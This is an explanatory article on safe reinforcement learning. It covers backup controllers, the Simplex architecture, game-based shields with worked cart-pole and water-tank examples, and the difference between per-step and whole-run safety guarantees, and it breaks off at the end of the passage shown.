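# Safe reinforcement learning with backup controllers, and how statistical safety guarantees weaken over time

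## How a backup controller protects a learning system

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program, called the agent, observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action, and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well the action turned out. Over many repetitions, the agent adjusts its policy, the rule that maps states to actions, to increase the total reward. For robots, the policy is usually a neural network, and engineers often train it in a simulator before installing it on a machine. However, as Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, these algorithms maximise reward without necessarily guaranteeing safety, either during learning or afterwards.

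One remedy leaves the learned policy unchanged and adds a second, much simpler controller whose only purpose is to keep the system safe. Engineers fix this backup controller's design before deployment. A shield either lets the learned policy's action through or replaces it with a safe one. The same arrangement works for any controller that nobody can fully trust, including a human. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic backup controller, which performs only one manoeuvre, then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on the approach, opens with this case.

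Proving a neural network policy safe before anyone uses it is hard, and the difficulty can grow very fast with the length of the run. Bastani, Li and Xu (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding*, timed one verification method on a small balancing task. Covering 25 steps took about 24 minutes, and by their rough extrapolation 200 steps would take more than 10³⁰ years. A failed proof also doesn't repair the policy. A backup controller only has to be safe, not good at the task, so it can be simple enough to analyse. Engineers can then retrain or replace the learned policy without redoing that analysis.

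### A cart that must move fast without dropping its pole

The standard toy problem in this field is the cart-pole, a cart that rolls along a track with a pole hinged to it. The pole falls over unless the cart moves to keep it balanced. The state is four numbers: the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. The action is a push to the left or right. In Bastani and colleagues' version, the cart should travel to the right at a set speed, and a run counts as unsafe once the pole leans more than 0.15 radians (about 8.6 degrees) from upright. Their learned policy was mostly safe under its training conditions, but on its own it did very badly when they lengthened the run from 200 steps to 1,000 and added random noise.

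The safe set is the set of states that the designer permits. For the cart, it contains every state in which the pole leans by 0.15 radians or less. A state can be in the safe set even when failure is unavoidable. For example, a pole that leans by 0.14 radians and is swinging outward fast is still in the safe set, but no push can stop it from passing the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer avoid the wall.

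Suppose a car is heading toward a wall, and full braking reduces its speed by one unit per unit of time. At speed v, it needs a distance of v²/2 to stop. If the wall is 8 units away, a car at speed 3 can stop in time because it needs only 4.5 units. At speed 4 it needs all 8 units, and at speed 5 it needs 12.5, so a collision is already unavoidable. Braking can prevent a collision exactly when v² is at most twice the distance to the wall.

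Those states form an invariant set, meaning a set of safe states that the system never leaves while a given controller runs. The controller is part of the definition. With weaker brakes the set shrinks, and with no controller specified there is no invariant set to speak of. (The vocabulary varies. In the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues, "safe set" means an invariant set, and the merely permitted states are the "constraint set".)

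For the cart, an invariant set is a small region around the state where the cart is still and the pole is upright. Inside this region, a balancing controller can hold the pole up indefinitely. The region needs some width because, although the exact balance point is also invariant in theory, the slightest nudge from there topples the pole.

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, points out that a shield that confined a robot to its resting states would never let it move. The shield therefore needs to allow recoverable states as well. A state is recoverable if the backup controller can bring the system from there into an invariant set within a fixed number of steps, without leaving the safe set on the way. For example, if a cart is moving fast with its pole slightly tilted, a decent backup controller can slow the cart and then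 balance the pole. In the 2021 experiments, the cart made no progress along the track when the shield's backup controller could only balance the pole and not slow the cart.

### The switching rule and why it works

Write f(x, u) for the state that follows state x after action u. The basic rule needs one look ahead:

- If f(x, learned policy's action) lies in the backup's invariant set, use the learned policy's action.
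- Otherwise, use the backup controller's action.

The car is again 8 units from the wall at speed 3, with decisions one unit of time apart. If the learned policy calls for full acceleration, after one step the car would be moving at speed 4 with 4.5 units left. It would need 8 units to stop, so the shield brakes instead. If the learned policy calls for holding the speed, the car would have 5 units left and need 4.5 to stop, so the shield allows the action. This uses up nearly all the margin, and the shield will probably have to brake at the next step, but the rule only requires that the backup can still stop the car before the wall.

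If a run starts in the invariant set, the shield keeps it safe at every step. To see why, suppose the current state is in the set. The shield allows the learned policy's action only if the next state will also be in the set. Otherwise, it uses the backup controller, which keeps the state in the set because the set is invariant under that controller. The next state is therefore in the set whichever controller acts. By induction, the system never leaves the set, which contains only safe states.

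The same argument applies to recoverable states, which makes it useful for the cart. If the backup can bring the cart safely to its balancing region in twenty steps, then after one step of the backup it can do so in nineteen. The backup therefore never takes the cart out of the set of recoverable states, so that set is also invariant under the backup. In 2019, Bastani proved that this version of the rule is safe when the dynamics are known and have no randomness.

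The proof requires no assumptions about the learned policy, so it holds even if the policy is badly trained. However, it does not guarantee that the system will complete its task. In a second task from the 2021 paper, a simulated bicycle had to get past two obstacles. In about half the runs, the shield switched to the controller that holds the bicycle still, and the bicycle stayed safe but made no further progress, probably because an obstacle was in the way.

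Designers separately choose how soon the learned policy gets control back. Under the rule above, it can return at the next step. The F-16's system holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Abrupt switching between controllers has its own drawbacks in any machine, and Hobbs and colleagues mention worn actuators and a less pleasant ride for passengers.

A guarantee of this kind usually fails because one of its assumptions is false. The run must start in the right set, the set must be invariant under the backup, the motion must be deterministic, and f must describe the real machine exactly. Hobbs and colleagues say that when a real system deviates significantly from its model, guarantees derived from the model are invalid. The invariance of the set also gets too little scrutiny. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*,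 observe that the original work on such systems and many recent papers assume a verified backup and a correct switching rule. They write that without that verification, all the safety guarantees are lost.

### Three promises that sound alike

Wind, bumps in the track and sensor noise make the cart's real motion partly unpredictable. The usual model accounts for this by adding a disturbance w, drawn at random at each step, so that the next state is f(x, u, w). The same action can then lead to different next states, so the shield can no longer check a single next state against the invariant set. The guarantee a designer can give depends on how the shield handles this and on the horizon T, the number of steps the guarantee covers. T may be infinite, as it was in the induction.

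Worst-case safety means that the system stays in the safe set for every possible disturbance w. This requires a robust invariant set, meaning one in which the backup can keep the system whatever the value of w. The shield must also approve an action only if every possible next state lies in that set. The same induction then proves safety. However, the disturbance must be bounded. If the noise on the pole's angle follows a normal distribution, arbitrarily large disturbances have a tiny probability of occurring, and no controller can withstand all of them. Even when the disturbance is bounded, planning for the worst case at every step can make the shield reject so many actions that the cart barely moves.

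The other two promises accept some probability of failure. Let ε be a small number such as 0.01. They differ in where the words "at every step" stand:

- Per-step safety: at every step, the probability that the approved action leaves the system recoverable is at least 1 − ε.
- Whole-run safety: the probability that the system is safe at every step up to T is at least 1 − ε.

A safety guarantee can limit the risk of each step or of a whole run. In a per-step guarantee, ε is the accepted probability that one approved action leads to a state the backup controller cannot rescue the system from. The system faces that risk again with each approved action, so the total risk grows. In a whole-run guarantee, ε covers all the steps together, which is what a person standing next to the machine cares about. A whole-run guarantee also limits the chance of being in an unsafe state at any particular moment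 to ε, but a per-step guarantee does not limit the risk of the whole run to ε. With a per-step risk of 0.01, a run of a thousand steps may be very likely to reach a state the backup cannot rescue it from, even though the per-step guarantee holds throughout.

The two readings give very different results on the bicycle task. Without a shield, the learned policy had an accident in every run, but it would have scored fairly well step by step because it was safe for most of each run.

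A shield that estimates risk by random simulation can underestimate it by chance, so a third number is needed. The confidence error δ is the probability that the test approves an action when the action's risk is above ε. δ comes from randomness in the computer's samples and ε from randomness in the wind and sensors, so reducing one does not reduce the other. δ is also not the share of approved actions that are too risky, because that share depends on how often the learned policy proposes such actions. If every proposed action is too risky, then every approved action is too, however small δ is.

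Some of the confusion comes from notation. Bastani and colleagues define "ε-safe" as a property of the whole, infinitely long run, and they prove a theorem about it for a shield that tightens its test as the run goes on. They note that practical implementations will probably keep ε and δ constant, which gives only a per-step guarantee. Their own experiments used the constant version, with a fixed 59 simulations per step, so the theorem's whole-run guarantee does not apply to the system they tested.

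### From factory upgrades to learned policies

The idea is older than its use in reinforcement learning. It came from industrial control, where factories kept using old software because a faulty upgrade could stop production. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, described the Simplex architecture, which lets engineers install new control software in a running system while trusted software stands by to take over. In their demonstration, which was similar to the cart-pole, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote the controller and added bugs of their choice. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, examined the control side of the method and applied it to a semiconductor manufacturing process.

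Lui Sha gave the general argument in a 2001 article under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity". According to Foo's slides *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, the article places the switching line at the edge of a recovery region well inside the permitted states, because switching just before the limit would leave too little room to recover. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with sorting. A system can run a fast, unverified sorting program, check that its output is in order, and fall back on a slow, verified program if the output is wrong or late. Often nobody can check whether a steering command is correct, so the switching rule tests whether the simple controller can still handle the state the command leads to. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software should stay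 within the limits of a secondary controller based on that of the older 747.

The word "shield" comes from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) used it for a component that corrects a circuit's outputs only when necessary and as little as possible. Alshiekh and colleagues brought it to reinforcement learning in a 2018 conference paper. In model predictive shielding, which Bastani introduced the following year, the shield runs simulations during operation to check that a backup controller would succeed. The 2021 paper extended this to random disturbances by sampling many simulations. Work on the older architecture continues. The 2025 system by Maderbacher and colleagues enlarges its set of recoverable states while it runs and tries to patch the backup controller where it falls short.

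The 2018 shield of Alshiekh and colleagues restricts single actions. It either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or corrects the agent's choice if it is unsafe. Designers compute this shield beforehand from a safety specification and a simplified model of the surroundings, and it contains no separate plan for bringing a cart to rest. Model predictive shielding, a later method, uses a complete backup controller that has such a plan and can keep control for as many steps as it needs to stop the cart.

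## Computing the permitted actions in advance

Before the machine runs, a program goes through every situation in the simplified model and records the actions that the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues will permit. During the run, the shield only has to look them up. The designer does not have to supply a backup controller, because every permitted action leaves at least one permitted action for the next step.

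The worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A controller opens and closes the inlet valve. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows beforehand, so an agent must learn which levels save energy.

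### From a written rule to a game

The designer first writes the safety rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The tank needs only two of its operators: G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". With one step per second, the rules are:

- G(level > 0) and G(level < 100): the tank never runs dry and never overflows.
- G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)): if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that.
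- G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)): the same holds for opening.

A known algorithm turns these formulas into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the events of a run one by one. In the tank example, the automaton's state records the valve's setting and how recently that setting changed. Any event that breaks a rule sends the automaton into an error state.

This only works for rules whose violation always shows within a finite time. The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a delivery drone. "The drone reaches its target within 30 minutes" is such a rule, but "the drone eventually reaches its target" is not, because no finite stretch of flight can prove it false. Some newer shields partly handle rules of the second kind. The one in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving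 Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also blocks actions that could trap the system in a loop where it never reaches one of its goals again.

Next, the designer writes a second automaton, the abstraction, which describes what the environment can do. The abstraction must allow every sequence of events that can happen in the real environment, and it may also allow some that can't. For the tank, it tracks the water level and allows any change that fits the limits on inflow and outflow. It leaves out the heater and needs no probabilities. It can be finite even if the real environment has infinitely many states.

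The program then combines the two automata into a game between two players. At each step, the environment player picks the next observation and the system player picks an action. The system player loses if the run ever breaks a rule. If the environment player makes a move that the abstraction excludes, the game enters what Alshiekh and colleagues call a paradise state, where the system player always wins, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. The tank's game has 602 states.

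Solving the game means finding the winning region, the set of states from which the system player can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment player does. As Könighofer and colleagues explain in their review, a program can find it by searching backwards from the states that already break a rule, which form the initial dangerous set. In each round, the program adds every state in which the environment player can answer every action of the system player with a move into the dangerous set. When a round adds nothing, the states outside the dangerous set are the winning region. The search takes time proportional to the size of the game.

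The shield permits an action if the next state is certain to lie in the winning region. In the terms of the previous section, the winning region is a robust invariant set for every controller that takes only permitted actions.

### Why the valve must stay shut above 93

Suppose the level is 98 and the valve has to stay open for one more second. Two litres may flow in and none out, so the tank may reach 100. The controller has no other action, so this state is dangerous. Level 96 with two seconds to go is also dangerous, because one second later the tank may be at 98 with one second to go.

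Suppose the level is 94 and the valve has been shut long enough to open again. If the controller opens it, the tank may be at 96 a second later with two seconds to go, which is a dangerous state. The shield therefore forbids opening. Level 94 is not itself dangerous, since the controller can leave the valve shut.

The highest level at which the controller can safely open the valve is 93. Three seconds at the fastest rate add 6 litres, which brings the tank to 99, and then the controller can close the valve. The lower limit follows in the same way. Closing the valve means three seconds without inflow, during which the tank can lose 3 litres. From level 4 it can fall to 1, but from level 3 it could run dry, so an open valve has to stay open until the level reaches 4.

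Both limits come from the rule about wear. If the controller could close the valve again after one second, opening it would be safe up to 97.

### Two proofs

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield is correct, meaning that it always has an action to offer and that the run never breaks a rule. By definition, the system player has at least one action in every state of the winning region that keeps the game there, so the list of permitted actions is never empty. The induction from the previous section then shows that the game never leaves the region. Each game state includes the state of the rule automaton, which reads the actual events of the run. If the run broke a rule, the automaton would be in its error state, and the winning region contains no game state with the automaton in error unless the environment has already done something that the abstraction excludes.

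If the starting state is outside the winning region, no such shield exists, and the 2025 review recommends relaxing the safety requirements if possible.

The second proof shows that the shield interferes minimally, blocking an action only when it has to. Suppose the shield blocks an action after a certain history. Then the environment player can force a violation after that action using only moves that the abstraction allows. Alshiekh and colleagues construct an environment that gives all those moves a probability above zero. This environment fits the abstraction and could have produced the same history, so the designer can't rule it out. A violation of a safety rule takes only finitely many steps, so it has a positive probability in this environment, whatever the agent does afterwards. A shield that allowed the action therefore could not guarantee safety.

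"Minimal" here is relative to the abstraction. If one litre always flowed out of the real tank each second, the level could rise by only 3 litres in three seconds. Opening the valve at 96 would then be harmless, but the shield would still block it. A vaguer abstraction makes the shield block more actions that would be harmless in the real system.

### Why the risk does not grow with time

The correctness proof shows that, as long as the environment fits the abstraction, no sequence of permitted actions, however long, can take the system out of the winning region. This is the worst-case guarantee from the previous section.

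*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022), a paper on shields built from learned models, includes a version of the tank with probabilities. An open valve lets in 1 or 2 litres with equal probability, and 0 or 1 litre flows out with equal probability. The worst-case shield always stops the controller from opening the valve at 94. Without the shield, opening it there would cause an overflow only if the level rose by 2 litres in each of the next three seconds, which has a probability of (1/4)³, or about 1.6%. But a controller that took this chance a hundred times would have about a 79% probability of causing at least one overflow.

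Like any worst-case guarantee, this one makes the agent too cautious, because the game treats rare events the same as common ones. In one of the review's demonstrations, gusts of wind sometimes pushed a delivery drone off course. The shield that allowed no risk sent the drone on a long detour, and the drone earned more reward with shields that allowed a small risk.

The guarantee fails if the abstraction leaves out something that can happen. If a faulty pressure regulator let in 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and flood the tank, even though the proof contained no error. Könighofer and colleagues make the same point about perception. A shield that keeps a system out of every state labelled "collision" still cannot make a camera recognise an obstacle.

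### Training with a shield in place

The agent can also train with the shield in place, so that it never breaks a rule while learning. A pre-shield, which lists the permitted actions, requires a learning algorithm that accepts such a list, and several common algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield, which corrects the agent's choice, works with any algorithm, and even with a finished policy that no longer learns. The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield then executes the highest-ranked safe one.

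Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on four tasks:

- In two small grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured areas in order without hitting walls. One grid also had bombs on which the robot could stay for at most two steps, and the other had a moving opponent. Computing the shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds. Only the robots without a shield ever broke a rule, and the robots with shields tended to learn faster.
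- A simulated car had to drive around a block. Its shield took 2 seconds to compute and used only one piece of information, namely which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.
- In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without any divers on board. The score was about the same with and without the shield.
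- In the water tank, agents with and without a shield both found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. That shield took less than a second to compute.

The proofs predict that there will be no violations, so observing none mainly confirms that the software and the abstractions were right. The faster learning is the more informative result, though it probably depends on the task. In another of the review's demonstrations, a drone had to deliver a package while a second drone tried to hit it. The shield handled the hardest part, and the agent learned in a fraction of the time. Könighofer and colleagues warn that shielding can also slow learning, because an agent that never encounters unsafe states may learn less about its task.

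### What reward an overridden action should get

Suppose the tank is at 95 and the agent proposes to open the valve. The post-shield keeps the valve shut, and the agent receives a reward. It is not obvious what the agent should learn from that reward about opening the valve.

Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent assign the action it proposed either a penalty or the reward it actually received. If it assigns the received reward, the agent may come to rate opening the valve at level 95 quite highly, because the shield keeps the valve shut when the agent chooses "open" at that level. The high rating does no harm while the shield is running.

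The evidence on penalties is mixed. In the grid world with the opponent, the only robot that found the best path submitted a ranking of three actions and received no penalties. By contrast, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) found that a penalty for each intervention improved training on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), which studies shields that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, offers a likely explanation. On a quadrotor task, only large penalties both reduced interventions and kept training stable. On a navigation task with an obstacle between the start and the goal, a small penalty worked best. The best safe route there runs along the edge of what the shield permits, so a large penalty presumably drives the agent away from it.

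A third possibility is to ignore the proposal and learn only from the action the shield executed. The 2025 review recommends tying the reward to that action. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) gives a reason: when many different proposals lead to the same executed action, common learning algorithms can overrate the unsafe proposals. However, Krasowski and colleagues note that this approach suits only some algorithms, because on-policy methods are designed to learn from actions their current policy chose, not from actions the shield substituted.

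### Convergence, and why the shield must stay on

Some learning algorithms are proven to converge to the best policy in any Markov decision process, an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Alshiekh and colleagues show that this guarantee still holds when a shield is added, because the environment and the shield together form another Markov decision process. In general, the agent must be able to observe the shield's state as well as the environment's for this to hold, and the way the shield chooses replacement actions must not change over time.

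Convergence alone doesn't show that the resulting policy is good. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that the best performance achievable with an ideal filter equals that of the best safe policy. Their filter is a post-shield that overrides an action only if it could take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can be kept safe forever. This filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the best result with it is at least as good as that of the best safe policy. The result can't be better, because the filter makes every policy safe. A shield computed from a rough abstraction also blocks some harmless actions, so its agent may learn a policy worse than the best safe one. The theorem doesn't cover how long training takes.

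Oh and colleagues assume that the same filter stays on after training. This matters in practice because an agent that receives the ordinary reward for overridden actions has no reason to avoid them, and penalties don't guarantee that it will. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of using a shield after training in a two-player version of the game *Snake*. Their shields estimate the risk of a collision over the next few moves and block actions whose risk is above a threshold. They trained agents in four ways, then had each agent play 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one.

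| How the agent trained | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalties | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty for each blocked action | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, penalty for each blocked action | 741 | 925 |

After the shield was removed, the agent that had trained without one did best, because it had crashed often enough to learn what to avoid. Penalties helped the others somewhat, but not enough to match it. With a shield, all four agents did about equally well, and none lost through a collision.

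*Distilling Safety Filters* attempts to train policies that can work without the filter by having them imitate the safe actions the filter executed. In theory, a policy that fits this data perfectly obeys every constraint it can sense. A real network fits the data only approximately, so this method doesn't guarantee safety.

Adding a shield only after training can be expensive too. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, trained an agent to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. When the shield was present from the start, the average cost was 6,912. When they added it to a finished policy, the cost was 11,371, because the shield kept overriding habits that the agent had learned without it. (They call these "pre-shielding" and "post-shielding", but they mean before and after training, not before and after the agent's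 choice.)

### When the game is too large

The search for dangerous states is fast relative to the size of the game, but that size grows exponentially with the number of variables. Dividing each of the cart-pole's four variables into 100 intervals gives a model with 100 million states. Doing the same for a drone with twelve variables gives 10²⁴ states. According to the 2025 review, the best current methods can handle billions of states.

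Leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety helps, as it did for the simulated car. Another way is to wait until the system is running and analyse only the situations that may arise soon. The *Snake* shields work like this, and looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second. A shield for a similar game that covered every situation in advance took about six hours to compute, though it looked only 10 steps ahead. However, when the analysis is done during the run, the agent can still get into a situation where every action is risky, because the analysis didn't look far enough ahead to find the danger.

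Continuous systems raise a further difficulty. Brorholt and colleagues study hybrid systems, in which smooth motion alternates with sudden jumps. In their main example, a ball loses a random share of its speed at each bounce, and a player who can hit it every 0.1 seconds has to keep it bouncing. Brorholt and colleagues divide the possible heights and speeds into small cells and play the safety game on the cells. This requires working out which cells the ball can reach from each cell, and in general no algorithm can do that exactly.

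Brorholt and colleagues therefore run simulations from a few evenly spaced points in each cell and record where they end. If a simulation from a point between the samples would have ended in a cell that none of them reached, the record is incomplete. The environment player then has fewer moves in the computed game than in reality, so the abstraction is no longer cautious. The correctness proof no longer applies to the real system, and the shield may permit an unsafe action.

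With 3.6 million cells and four sample points per dimension, the sampling method took 19 minutes. A program that computes a guaranteed overestimate of the reachable cells took 41 hours, but its shield is safe by construction.

To check the sampled shields, Brorholt and colleagues ran a million episodes with an agent that acted at random. The ball's shield failed with larger cells and only two points per dimension. With four or more points, they saw no failures and reported with 99% confidence that at least 99.9999% of episodes are safe. For three other systems, including the car, the figure was 99.9995%. A million episodes without a failure support only the lower figure, since a failure rate of five in a million would produce no failures less than 1% of the time. The higher figure would need about five million episodes without a failure.

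One of their results shows how sampling can hide a problem. For a voltage converter with large cells, two sample points per dimension produced a shield that passed the random test. With three or four points, the program found additional transitions and classified the starting state as unsafe. The first shield existed only because the sampling had missed those transitions, and a designer who had stopped at two points would not have known that the game had no solution. The converter itself could still be safe, because large cells make the game too pessimistic. With smaller cells, the program found a shield at every sampling density they tried.

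The guarantee now also limits how often an episode fails, so the risk of a failure grows with the number of episodes, unlike for the water tank. It applies to an agent that acts at random, which Brorholt and colleagues chose because a trained agent might behave too well to test the shield. However, a trained agent may also go directly to cells that random actions rarely reach.

*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) avoids cells by defining safety rules directly over continuous states and actions, as real robots require.

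### What software now automates

Shields have spread slowly among people who train agents, partly because of the work involved. Until recently, users of Tempest, a program that computes shields, had to write a model in a specialised language, run the program from the command line, and build its output into their training code by hand. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents two tools that remove much of this work. TempestPy computes a shield in Python and attaches it to a training environment with a few lines of code. MiniGridSafe is a collection of small grid worlds with slippery floors and hostile opponents, and it generates the model of each world automatically.

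They also added algorithms that give reliable results for games that mix chance with an opponent. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. With a shield that allowed no risk, the agent soon learned to reach the goal and kept away from the adversary, but without a shield it never learned to avoid the adversary properly.

Outside these grid worlds, the user still has to do the hardest part by hand, which is to write the model and a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. A mistake in either can invalidate the guarantee. The software also stores every state of the model individually, which restricts it to small problems. Pranger and Könighofer plan to use more compact representations and to generate models automatically for a robotics simulator.

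## Choosing backup controllers and proving them safe

When a machine has too many states for a safety game, the designer can supply a backup controller and prove it safe only near a few well-chosen states. The proof can be short when the machine is at rest in those states, because a parked car or a landed drone needs very little control to stay as it is.

### The part that needs a proof and the part that doesn't

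Bastani and colleagues build their backup from two controllers. A recovery policy drives the system towards a safe resting state, and a stabilising controller takes over near that state and keeps the system there.

A rest point is a state x̄ in the safe set paired with an action ū that leaves the state unchanged when there is no disturbance, so f(x̄, ū, 0) = x̄. The cart has a rest point at every position on the track, with the cart still, the pole upright and still, and zero push. The bicycle has one at every obstacle-free position and every heading, with zero speed.

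The designer must prove only that the stabilising controller keeps the system inside a known region around the rest point indefinitely. The recovery policy needs no proof, because the shield simulates it before each action and checks that it brings the system into this region. A poor recovery policy does not make the machine less safe, but it fails this check more often, so the shield blocks more of the learned policy's actions and the machine gets less done.

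The recovery policy can therefore be an unverified neural network, and Bastani and colleagues trained theirs by reinforcement learning. They started each training run from a safe state that the learned policy had reached after a random number of steps, up to 199, so the recovery policy practised on situations the learned policy gets into. Its reward at each step was minus the distance to the nearest rest point.

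The stabilising controller is a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard tool of control engineering. Close to a rest point, the motion of a smooth system is almost linear, so twice the deviation has about twice the effect. If e = x − x̄ is the deviation from rest, the next deviation is approximately Ae + B(u − ū), where the matrices A and B contain the derivatives of f with respect to the state and the action. LQR computes a matrix K such that the action u = ū + Ke minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort over time. The next deviation is then approximately (A + BK)e. For the cart, the push is a weighted sum of the cart's position error, its speed, the pole's lean, and the rate at which the lean changes, and K contains the four weights.

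### How far from rest the proof reaches

The linear model leaves out the disturbance and the curvature of the real motion. Let Δ(r) be an upper limit on the combined size of these two errors for every state within distance r of the rest point and every possible disturbance. Suppose also that A + BK shrinks every distance at least by a factor α below 1. If the system is within distance r of rest, its distance after one step is at most

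αr + Δ(r).

At the edge of a ball of radius r around the rest point, the controller pulls the system inward by at least (1 − α)r per step, and the errors can push it outward by at most Δ(r). If **Δ(r) ≤ (1 − α)r**, the system cannot leave the ball, so the ball is a robust invariant set, provided that it also lies inside the safe set.

For example, a one-variable system might have α = 0.9 and Δ(r) = w + 0.5r², where w is the largest possible effect of the disturbance and 0.5r² comes from curvature. The condition is then w + 0.5r² ≤ 0.1r, which holds for radii between 0.1 − √(0.01 − 2w) and 0.1 + √(0.01 − 2w).

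With w = 0.004, the ball is invariant for radii from about 0.055 to 0.145. At radius 0.02, the inward pull at the edge is only 0.002, which is less than the disturbance. At radius 0.2, the pull is 0.02, but curvature raises the total error to 0.024. No radius works when w exceeds 0.005, and at w = 0.005 only a radius of 0.1 does.

The largest valid radius that fits in the safe set is usually the best choice, since it gives the recovery policy a bigger target. If the system enters this ball near its edge, the controller gradually pulls it in to a distance of about 0.055.

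In this example, the largest tolerable disturbance is (1 − α)²/2, so a controller with α = 0.8 could withstand four times as much as one with α = 0.9 if nothing else changed. However, a more forceful controller usually has a larger K, which turns small deviations into large actions and so tends to increase the curvature error. In Bastani and colleagues' bound on Δ(r), the curvature term grows with K and with the number of state variables to the power 3/2. If the other constants stay the same, going from the cart's four variables to a drone's twelve multiplies that term by about five and divides the tolerable disturbance by the same factor. Failing to find an invariant ball for a machine with many state variables may therefore mean only that the bound is too pessimistic.

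Anyone implementing the method should solve the inequality directly. The paper describes the correct condition in words, but its printed formula for the radius maximises Δ(r)/(1 − α) over all balls that fit in the safe set. With w = 0.006 and a safe set that extends 0.15 from the rest point, that formula gives a radius of about 0.17, so the ball extends outside the safe set. In this example, no ball satisfies the condition.

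The condition on α also depends on how the designer measures distance. Suppose the deviation has two components, and each step turns (a, b) into (0.9a + b, 0.8b). Every deviation eventually dies out, but (0, 1) first becomes (1, 0.8), which is farther from rest, so no α below 1 works with ordinary distance. Bastani and colleagues point out that a change of coordinates can fix this. In coordinates aligned with the matrix's eigenvectors (the directions it only stretches or shrinks), each step reduces distances to at most 0.9 of their previous value. The ball becomes an ellipsoid in the original variables, so the designer has to recompute Δ(r) and check that the ellipsoid fits in the safe set.

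In some directions, no change of coordinates brings α below 1. Bastani and colleagues mention a car with its brakes on as an example that satisfies the condition, but if a gust pushes a parked car sideways, the brakes don't move it back, so α is 1 in that direction. The designer then needs a separate argument that repeated gusts can't push the car out of the safe set.

### Several rest points, one invariant set

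Most machines have many rest points, so the designer can compute an LQR controller and a ball for each one. When the system is inside several balls, Bastani and colleagues' backup uses the controller whose rest point is closest. If the system is outside all of them, the backup uses the recovery policy.

The union of the balls is invariant under this backup. From any state in the union, the backup runs the controller of a ball that contains that state. The controller keeps the system in that ball, so the next state is also in the union. The same argument applies at every step, even if the backup chooses a different ball. The balls don't have to overlap.

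The cart moves the same way wherever it is on the track, so the designer can reuse one K and one radius everywhere. The union then covers every position on the track, with the cart nearly still and the pole nearly upright. The cart can stop close to where it is instead of returning to its starting point, so recovery takes fewer steps.

Each set in the union must satisfy the whole safety requirement. Suppose one backup brakes to keep a car from hitting the wall ahead, and another accelerates to keep it from being hit from behind. Combining them does not protect the car from both dangers, even in the intersection of the two sets, because braking may take the car out of the second set and accelerating may take it out of the first.

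Switching between backups can also make the commands jump. *SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) replaces the switch with a filter that always chooses the action closest to the desired one, subject to limits on how fast the system may approach the edge of the combined set. (Such filters use control barrier functions, which measure how far inside a set the system is.) The filter relaxes the limits for sets that the system is currently outside. Its commands vary continuously with the state, but this requires that a single action satisfy the limits for all the sets wherever several overlap. The designer has to check this condition, although the combined set is invariant without it.

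In one simulation by Ong and colleagues, a satellite with weak actuators had to keep its heat shield within a fixed angle of a given direction, but the desired motion repeatedly crossed that limit. They used five backup controllers, one that settled the satellite at the centre of the permitted range and four that settled it halfway to the edge in different directions. With all five, the satellite followed the desired motion right up to the limit, which it could not reach with a single backup.

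### Making the backup reach further

A larger invariant set also reduces computation during operation, because simulated recoveries can end sooner. Longer predictions are more sensitive to noise too, as Hobbs and colleagues note. However, large invariant sets are much harder to find than small ones.

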